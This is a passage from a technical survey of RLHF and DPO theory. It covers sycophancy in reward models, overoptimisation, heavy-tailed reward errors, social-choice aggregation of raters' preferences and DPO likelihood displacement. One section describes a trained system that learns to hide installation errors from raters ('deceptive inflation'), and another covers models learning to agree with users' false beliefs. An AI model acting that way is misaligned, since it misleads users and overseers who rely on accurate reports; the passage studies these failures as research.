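Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, with little difference between reward models of 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. Picking the highest-scoring of $N$ drafts made agreement more common on those prompts as $N$ grew, and less common on the rest. A model trained with PPO also agreed with false beliefs more often than it had before reinforcement learning.

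The theory nearly guarantees the result for $N$ drafts, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the drafts. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is more informative, but it doesn't show that raters caused the tilt. Shapira and colleagues collected no choices from raters. They also acknowledge that the agreeing answers and corrections came from different instructions, so tone may explain part of the gap. They rely on Sharma and colleagues for evidence of the raters' bias. That 2024 study found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

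Their proposed correction changes RLHF's optimum as little as possible. Among the policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the reference does, they find the one with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi^*$. It is also the optimum for ordinary RLHF with a penalty subtracted from the reward of every agreeing answer:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\Big\}$$

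where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's agreeing answers and corrections. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.41 at every $\beta$, which cancels the reward gap and brings agreement back to 30 per cent. That is all it aims to do, since the constraint stops agreement from rising but doesn't reduce it.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction that works, but they did not train a model with it. A developer would need a detector for agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer would also need to know which prompts contain a false user belief, because the penalty applies only to those.

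### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters may also prefer the wrong behaviour because they can't see what the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI system that runs commands on a computer while the rater sees only a log. The rater uses the log to form a belief about what happened and estimates the expected reward under that belief. The rater's choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected rewards in place of the true ones. A reward fitted to those choices measures how good each log looks to the rater, and RLHF trains the system to maximise it.

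One of their examples is a system that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 1 to the user, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −1. A failure with the error hidden is worth −1.5, because the user has to discover it later. Half of all attempts fail. The log is empty both when the system hides a failure and when it makes no attempt, and a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the system hid a failure.

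| Behaviour | True average value | Average value the rater expects |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the installation and show errors | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt the installation and hide errors | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Make no attempt | 0 | −0.30 |

RLHF therefore trains the system to hide errors, the worst of the three options. Showing errors would look better only if the rater suspected a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time.

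Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to raters than an optimal one would, and raters overestimate it more than they would the optimal one. The definition doesn't require the system to intend anything. A suspicious rater causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. If a successful installation leaves no message and the rater tends to assume that nothing happened, the system learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that, when events fully determine what the rater sees, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true one must show at least one of these faults. The result extends to DPO, which fits the same choices.

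A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could allow for those beliefs, but this doesn't always help. In the installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the system was suppressing errors. The raters' choices therefore reveal only an average of the values of these two outcomes, so a reward can fit the choices perfectly while putting an enormous value on success with errors suppressed. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that knew the simulated rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Real raters' beliefs are unknown and vary from person to person, so it may be more practical to combine cheap judgements of partial evidence with some expensive judgements of everything the system did.

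### Why low average error is not enough

Even when raters judge well and see everything, the learned reward will be slightly wrong. As with offline data, training can still go wrong when the reward model accurately predicts new comparisons, because optimisation favours the responses with the highest learned rewards, which tend to be ones the model has overrated.

Suppose the reference policy writes a terrible response once in a million attempts. The true reward is −1 for that response and 0 for every other. The reward model gives the terrible response 1.5 and makes no other mistake, so its average error over the reference policy's responses is 0.0000025. A test on 100,000 pairs would probably not include the response. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the response by $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million, and writes it 77 per cent of the time. The true expected reward falls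 from about 0 to −0.77.

More generally, if a response has probability $q$ under the reference policy, a learned reward lead of $\beta\ln(1/q)$ makes it about as likely as all the other responses together. An error of that size adds only about $q\,\beta\ln(1/q)$ to the average error, which goes to zero as $q$ does. So even a tiny average error can make the optimal policy choose a response about half the time, if that response is rare enough. Raising $\beta$ doesn't rule this out, because an error on a still rarer response has the same effect. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) argues that low training error does not guarantee a small loss after optimisation.

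The bound based on the coverage coefficient allows this outcome. The policy in the example has a coefficient of about 586,000. Multiplying its square root, 766, by the root-mean-square error of 0.0025 gives 1.9, almost exactly the policy's average reward error. Enough comparisons would expose the mistake if the reward model could represent the true reward. They would not help if the network couldn't distinguish the terrible response from good ones, or if raters overrated it too.

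If the learned reward is within $\delta$ of the true reward for every response, the RLHF objective is within $\delta$ of its true value for every policy, so the policy it selects is guaranteed to be at most $2\delta$ worse than the best one. But no developer can check the reward's error on every possible response.

### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty protects against some reward errors, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives conditions under which it does. It writes the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and considers how often extreme values occur among the reference policy's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Financial returns are a standard example.

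If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward a lot with little KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reward for a response from the reference policy exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for any $x$ above 1. The reference policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that does so 0.5 per cent of the time gains about 7.5 in average learned reward, for a KL divergence of 0.07. Raising the chance of scoring above 100,000 from $10^{-15}$ to 0.005 per cent gains the same 7.5 for a divergence of only 0.001. If the probability were $e^{-x}$ instead, raising the chance of scoring above 1,000 to 0.5 per cent would gain 5, for a divergence of about 5.

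These policies are almost identical to the reference, so their true reward is almost unchanged, provided the true reward is not itself heavy-tailed. The paper names the effect after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the formula for $\pi^*$, heavy tails make $Z(x)$ infinite at every $\beta$, so the RLHF objective has no maximum. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them.

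If the reward model's error has light tails and is independent of the true reward, optimizing with the KL penalty still increases the true reward. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into one part for the true reward and one for the error, and the error's part cancels when we average the true reward over $\pi^*$. As long as $Z(x)$ is finite, the optimum has the same average true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same $\beta$, although its KL divergence from the reference is larger. This average keeps rising as $\beta$ shrinks.

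Independence is a demanding condition, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero. The paper illustrates this with true rewards that follow a standard normal distribution. Responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. If a developer accepts only responses whose learned reward exceeds a very high threshold, nearly all of them have true rewards between −1 and 1. The paper gives 0 as the limit of their average true reward as the threshold rises. By my calculation the limit is 1, because the better responses in that range need a smaller error to pass. Either way, the average true reward doesn't keep growing with the threshold.

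The researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for the larger model on random tokens, where the result was ambiguous. The researchers then searched for the token sequences with the highest rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that a policy using it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and raise its average reward by about 0.02.

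This is reassuring about those two models, but it measures the tail of the reward rather than of the error, and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. A bounded reward, such as IPO's win rate, removes the danger from heavy tails but not from rare responses, where an error of 2.5 was enough.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation against a learned reward continues. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They optimised against each proxy with PPO or with best-of-$n$, which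 draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward, measured from its starting level:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

The constants depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. According to the formulas, best-of-$n$ loses its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000.

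Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, so some of the fall in gold reward comes from having too little data. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, which is a reason not to use KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

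If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward would rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy, equal to the gold reward's share of the total variance. With equal variances, half of each apparent gain would be real. Because the gold reward fell instead, Gao and colleagues concluded that some other kind of error must be present. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors depend on the true reward, so that responses with large errors in their favour tend to be bad. It allows that the models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, might instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

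DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a different loss, at seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weaker penalties, the models did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse soonest. IPO declined less than the other two methods, with little or no decline at the largest size.

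The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ did about equally well. Adjusting for length changed the curves but did not stop the decline, so the decline was not only due to models exploiting a preference for longer answers. GPT-4's verdicts are also a stand-in for human judgement, and the largest models tested had 6.9 billion parameters.

Rafailov and colleagues also compared each policy's win rate with how accurately its implicit reward picked the preferred response. The two had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They were weakly correlated for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer tracking held-out accuracy during training could not have told from it that the summaries were getting worse.

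## One reward for people who disagree

Raters often disagree, and a standard reward model learns from all their choices together, with no record of who made which. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a value that everyone shares. If raters disagree because they want different things, there is no shared value to estimate, and fitting one reward to their choices amounts to counting votes. In their review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out that developers end up with a particular voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral.

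### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, facts that only the rater could see, and passing errors of judgement.

Let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that a rater picked at random prefers response $a$ to response $b$. The Borda count of $a$ is the average of $p(a,b)$ over the possible opponents $b$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting on pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count. The proof follows from the fact that maximum likelihood matches each response's expected wins to its actual ones. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards $\hat r$ satisfy

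$$\sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b) \;=\; \sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(\hat r_a-\hat r_b)$$

The left side is the Borda count up to a constant factor. The right side is larger for a response with a higher fitted reward, so that response must also have a higher Borda count.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for each response. It also includes a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists and leaves the order of the responses unchanged. The rewards match the Borda count only in this order, so the theorem can't be used to predict how far apart they will be.

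### Five voters and three colours

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| Red against green | 5 to 0 |
| Blue against red | 3 to 2 |
| Blue against green | 3 to 2 |

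Red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda count, although a majority prefers blue to each of its rivals. The Bradley-Terry rewards are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. They imply that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, when the true figure is 40 per cent. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy that is optimal for both RLHF and DPO gives red about 95 per cent of the time. Without green in the comparisons, the optimal policy would give blue 98 per cent of the time, even though green is nobody's first choice and everyone prefers red to it.

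Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure, because they want a model to follow the majority. But red has a good claim to win because it is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. If each person values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, the total values are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, the same as the win counts. With these values, Borda count picks red, the colour with the highest average value, while majority voting picks blue.

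The case for red depends on those equal steps. Suppose the three blue supporters value blue at 4, red at 1 and green at 0. The totals become 12 for blue, 7 for red and 2 for green. Blue now has both the highest average value and a majority against every rival. Bradley-Terry fitting still puts red first, because the votes in the table are the same whether the blue supporters like blue a little or a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that no method can always recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons, however many there are.

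They also identify a case in which the problem disappears. If the variation that hidden context causes in people's values has the same distribution for every response and is independent across responses, the fitted rewards rank responses in the same order as their average values. Momentary errors of judgement might meet this condition. Differences in what people want usually don't, because they make particular responses more valuable to particular people.

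Majority voting would not always help the people whom Borda count neglects. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for American college applicants. Most of the applicants come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20 per cent gain 10, including it gains users 1.2 units on average. With only two options, Borda count and majority voting both leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

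### What voters and developers can change

The blue supporters could make blue win by misreporting their preferences. If they claimed to prefer green to red, red would have 4 wins, green 5 and blue 6. Contractors who judge random pairs have little to gain from this, but customers whose ratings are used in training might benefit.

Developers can also change the result unintentionally through the pairs they collect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit rewards follow a version of Borda count that weights each competing response by how often it appears in the data. In the colour example, red comes first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. A model that had learned to avoid green would write new pairs with almost no green, and comparing those pairs would put blue first.

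To see how often this matters, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often they sampled each option could reorder the options on 306 questions, about a fifth of the total, and change the top option on 136.

A developer can at least detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of one score. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The responses explained 0.53 of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the two parts. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response on 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring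 each response near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The tests covered reward models but not policies trained on them.

### DPO and the average reward

Shirali and colleagues group people into types, each with its own reward function, and look for the single policy that maximizes average reward across types minus the usual KL penalty. They argue that a weighted average is the only sensible way to combine the rewards, because comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant. For example, adding 10 to all of one type's rewards doesn't change the predicted choices, but it could change the policy selected by a rule that helps the worst-off type.

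DPO does not maximise this average. In one of their examples, three equally common types of rater judge summaries. The first type gives long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the second gives them 0, 1 and 4, and the third gives them 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1. If each type's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and all pairs are equally common, raters pick the medium summary over either alternative 50.3 per cent of the time, so DPO ranks it first. Because this preference is so slight, a model trained with DPO writes medium summaries 36 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference policy is uniform. Maximising average reward with the same $\beta$ and reference policy would produce them about 2 per cent of the time.

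The error arises because DPO treats the average of the types' choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability for the average reward. These differ because $\sigma$ flattens at large reward gaps, so a strong preference raises the average choice probability little more than a moderate one. Shirali and colleagues derive a correction that depends on how much the reward gap varies between types. Anonymous comparisons can't reveal this variation, but pairs of comparisons by the same person can. In a simulation, the correction moved DPO's policy towards the correct one.

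Exact recovery is possible if every type judges every pair. Write $\Delta_u$ for type $u$'s reward gap between responses $y$ and $y'$. If each type follows Bradley-Terry, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all types pick } y)}{P(\text{all types pick } y')} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

So we can recover the sum of the gaps, and therefore their average, from the pairs on which all types agree. Fitting DPO to those pairs alone, with the implicit reward gap multiplied by the number of types, is consistent but discards most of the data. In the summary example, the three types would agree only 9 per cent of the time when comparing a long summary with a medium one, and less than 2 per cent when comparing a long one with a short one. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the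 policy and the reference must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

They tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three artificial types of annotator who cared only about length. On held-out pairs, DPO's implicit reward agreed with the true average reward 67.4 per cent of the time when trained on anonymous labels and 71.7 per cent with the new loss. To build the training set, they redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the experiment doesn't show how much is lost by discarding data. An ordinary reward model trained on anonymous labels did much better than either version of DPO, at 89.6 per cent.

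Shirali and colleagues consider it more practical to train a separate reward model for each type of rater, average the models' scores, relabel the data with the average and then run DPO. This method uses every comparison and is consistent, provided that each type's reward is learnable. It requires training and storing an extra model for each type, and knowing which type each rater belongs to.

Separate reward models also bring back the problem of scale. Types that choose more consistently have larger rewards, so a plain average gives them more influence, but the comparisons don't show whether their members care more or only read more carefully.

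### Which voting axioms hold

Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this approach suits people with legitimate differences in values, while maximum likelihood suits raters who are making noisy guesses at a common truth, such as the right dose of a medicine.

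They examine two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the fitted reward should produce it. In the colour example, the fitted reward violates majority consistency when rewards can take any values. Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality, because if everyone prefers one response to another, people also choose it over any third response at least as often as they choose the other.

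Ge and colleagues show that Pareto optimality can also fail when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of voters value both features equally and rank the responses $a$, $b$, $c$. The other third only want less of the first feature and rank them $c$, $b$, $a$. The Bradley-Terry fit puts a weight of 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second. Suppose a near-copy of $c$ with features (−0.01, 0.02) is then added. Every voter values the copy 0.01 more than $c$, but its fitted reward is about 0.005 lower than $c$'s. Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of $a$ and $b$, so that the extra comparisons barely change the weights.

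A weighted sum could produce the majority's ranking in this example, so the fit fails majority consistency too, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes. Ge and colleagues prove that the same failures occur for a broad family of convex losses. Using only the majority's preference on each pair restores majority consistency but never Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues also design a rule that satisfies both, but it chooses among rankings directly instead of minimising the kind of loss developers use to train reward models.

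Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, look for a remedy within ordinary training. They attribute the failure to a limit on reward gaps. When voters disagree, a large gap in either direction increases the loss, so training keeps the gaps limited, uses them for the comparisons that affect the loss most, and neglects the rest. More flexible rewards don't remove the problem, since Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Under some further assumptions, it does hold for rewards that are weighted sums of features if the comparisons point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length, but majority consistency can fail even then.

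Their positive result therefore supports choosing the comparisons carefully, and it covers only one of the axioms. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) overstate this result in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* when they describe it as showing that reweighting the loss can enforce both axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy do credit a 2025 paper by Procaccia and colleagues with a reweighting that protects against near-duplicate responses.

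These violations may be less harmful than they sound. Ge and colleagues' example needs two almost identical responses, and so does Hollender and Kraiczy's proof for polynomials. In the numerical example, each voter loses 0.01 from the wrong order. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous, as Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge. They are more concerned about training on a few written principles, with each principle treated as a voter. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

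Dong and colleagues also report a result in RLHF's favour. According to Xiao and colleagues (2025), RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency if a single rater labels each pair. It also satisfies Condorcet consistency, meaning that if one response beats every rival by majority vote (a Condorcet winner), RLHF ranks it first.

The colour example suggests why single labels might help. If one person judges each pair and every label matches the majority, blue beats both rivals and any good fit ranks it first. But when different people chosen at random supply the labels, blue wins both comparisons only 36 per cent of the time. Pooling many similar prompts would also bring back the split votes, because the labels would disagree from one prompt to another. How far the result applies to language models therefore depends on how much the reward model pools.

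### Cycles that no reward can fit

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose that, from best to worst, Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. As in the earlier example, Bradley-Terry gives all three colours the same reward.

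Dong and colleagues ask whether a better representation would help. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, its embedding, and computes a score from it, so responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. They split the excess loss, which is the loss that the best possible predictor would avoid, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from differences between responses that the embedding doesn't capture, and the agreement cost comes from differences that it captures but no single reward can fit. In this example, all the excess loss is embedding loss if the embedding merges two of the three colours, and agreement cost if it separates them. The same division applies to DPO.

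They conclude that a richer representation can be worse, and in experiments with jokes, sushi rankings and artificial data the total was often lowest at a medium embedding size. The theory doesn't quite support this conclusion. A finer embedding can always give equal rewards to responses that a coarser one merged, so its best achievable loss cannot be higher. In the colour example, that loss is 0.057 per pair with either embedding. The rise at larger sizes probably comes from how they fitted or restricted the rewards. Their conclusion that no embedding removes the loss caused by a cycle is more secure.

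### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives up the single reward and works with the choice probabilities directly. It looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big]$$

An opponent can always copy the policy and tie with it, so the best achievable value is one half. No other policy's answers would beat the optimal policy's more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that returns a probability for each option. In the five-voter example it always picks blue. For Ana, Bob and Carla it picks each colour a third of the time, which ties with any opponent.

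*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle must exist whenever no response is a Condorcet winner. A cycle can also exist when there is a winner, among responses that all lose to it. Nash learning then returns the winner despite the cycle, but no Bradley-Terry reward can fit all the choices.

Another advantage of maximal lotteries is that adding clones of an option doesn't change the probabilities of unrelated options. Under Borda count, adding near-copies of green to the data can move red above blue. Independence from clones is useful for language models, which can paraphrase any answer in many ways. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) shows that maximal lotteries are the only rule of a certain kind with three properties: the rule is independent of clones in this sense, it accepts any option that no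 majority opposes, and a lottery that is best for each of two groups separately is also best for the two combined.

The guarantees hold for the game as written above. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as language-model training normally does, can alter which of the axioms hold. Learning from a fixed dataset is also harder without a single reward, because the data must cover both the learned policy and the policies that do best against it.

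Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each artificial population and compared PPO with a self-play method that approximates maximal lotteries. In the five-voter population, the PPO model nearly always answered red, but nearly always answered blue when they removed green. The self-play model nearly always answered blue in both cases. In the population with cyclic preferences, the PPO model settled on green every time, probably because of small accidents in training, while the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time. The results match the theory closely, but the task had one prompt, three one-word answers and no human raters. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list estimating people's preferences, and how they depend on context, as a central unsolved problem.

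### Whose preferences count

A maximal lottery doesn't assign probability in proportion to support. Suppose 35 per cent of people rank three colours in the order red, blue, green; 30 per cent rank them blue, green, red; 25 per cent green, red, blue; and 10 per cent green, blue, red. Majorities then prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. The maximal lottery gives red and blue 37.5 per cent each and green 25 per cent, although green is the first choice of 35 per cent. If half of the people who rank the colours green, blue, red come to prefer red to blue, the lottery gives each colour a third, so red's probability falls even though more people now prefer it to blue.

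Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that neither RLHF nor Nash learning represents raters' preferences proportionally. Without a KL penalty, both methods always give the answer that a majority prefers, even if the majority is slight. With a penalty, if two answers start out equally likely and 51 per cent of raters prefer one, RLHF gives that answer 60 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and exactly 51 per cent at $\beta = 1$.

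Random dictatorship, the most direct proportional rule, chooses each option with probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. But pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to compute that share. If half the population ranks red, blue, green and the other half ranks green, blue, red, every comparison splits evenly. Every comparison also splits evenly if half ranks red, green, blue and the other half ranks blue, green, red, but then nobody ranks green first.

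| Rule | Five-voter example | Ana, Bob and Carla | Can anonymous comparisons determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (Bradley-Terry fitting) | Red | Three-way tie | Yes, but it depends on which pairs raters compare |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | Blue | A third each | Yes |
| Highest average reward | Depends on strength of preference | Depends on strength of preference | No |
| Random dictatorship | Red 40%, blue 60% | A third each | No |

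Kim and colleagues' own method finds which first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons. For example, the share of people who rank red first can't exceed the share who prefer red to green. The method then builds a policy that gives each option a probability of at least some fraction of its supporters' share, and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Developers who prefer majority rule can adjust a setting to move the policy towards the Condorcet winner.

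All of these rules take the pool of raters as given. Shirali and colleagues call how to combine people's rewards a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. In the college example, with four high-income users for every low-income one, Borda count and Nash learning drop the Pell Grant information, and random dictatorship includes it a fifth of the time. If the pool contained only applicants who qualify for the grant, every rule would include the information every time.

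## What training does in practice, and how RLHF and DPO compare

Each of these rules for combining people's preferences selects an optimal policy, and so do the RLHF and DPO objectives. But training takes only a limited number of small steps towards an optimum, and the model can get worse while the loss falls.

### What a DPO step changes

For one recorded pair with implicit reward gap $g$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$. Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters $\theta$ change, is

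$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. The first term in the brackets makes the chosen response more likely, and the second makes the rejected one less likely. The factor $1-\sigma(g)$ shrinks as the gap widens.

The loss depends on the two probabilities only through $g$. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −100, and training takes the chosen one to −110 and the rejected one to −130. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $g$ rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, even though the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely.

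This can happen although one of the two terms pushes the chosen response up, because both responses depend on the same parameters. Write $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the two gradients in the brackets. After a small step, the changes are proportional to

$$\log\pi(y_w):\;\; \|u_w\|^2 - u_w\cdot u_l \qquad\qquad \log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l):\;\; \|u_w-u_l\|^2$$

The second quantity is never negative, so a small step doesn't narrow the gap. The first is negative whenever the overlap $u_w\cdot u_l$ is larger than $\|u_w\|^2$, in which case lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. If every response had its own adjustable score, the first quantity would be $1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)$, which is always positive, but a language model can't adjust one response without affecting others.

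### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the chosen responses' average log-probability falls while the loss improves. The probability that the chosen responses lose must go to other responses. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

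Their explanation starts from how a language model scores the next token. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$, and each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$. The token's score is $W_z\cdot h$, and a higher score means a higher probability. If the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens with vectors $W_+$ and $W_-$, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_+-W_-$. This changes the score of any token in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_+-W_-)$. A token's score can therefore rise because the token is unlike the rejected one, even if it is also unlike the chosen one.

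For example, suppose the first number in each vector measures how negative an answer is and the second measures how emphatic it is. No is (1, 0), Never is (2, 1) and Yes is (−1, 0). Training the model to prefer No over Never moves $h$ in the direction (−1, −1), towards less negative and less emphatic answers. Each step of (−1, −1) lowers the score of No by 1 and of Never by 3, and raises the score of Yes by 1. In the table, $h$ starts at $(1.5, -3)$, $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model is the reference.

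| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.786 | 0.175 | 0.039 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.715 | 0.022 | 0.263 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.001 | 0.730 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.047 | under 0.0001 | 0.953 | 0.002 |

The probability of "No" rises a little at first, while "Never" still has probability to lose. After that, probability shifts from "No" to "Yes", and the loss keeps falling. The RLHF objective would penalize the last policy for its KL divergence of 2.9, but the DPO loss has no term for "Yes".

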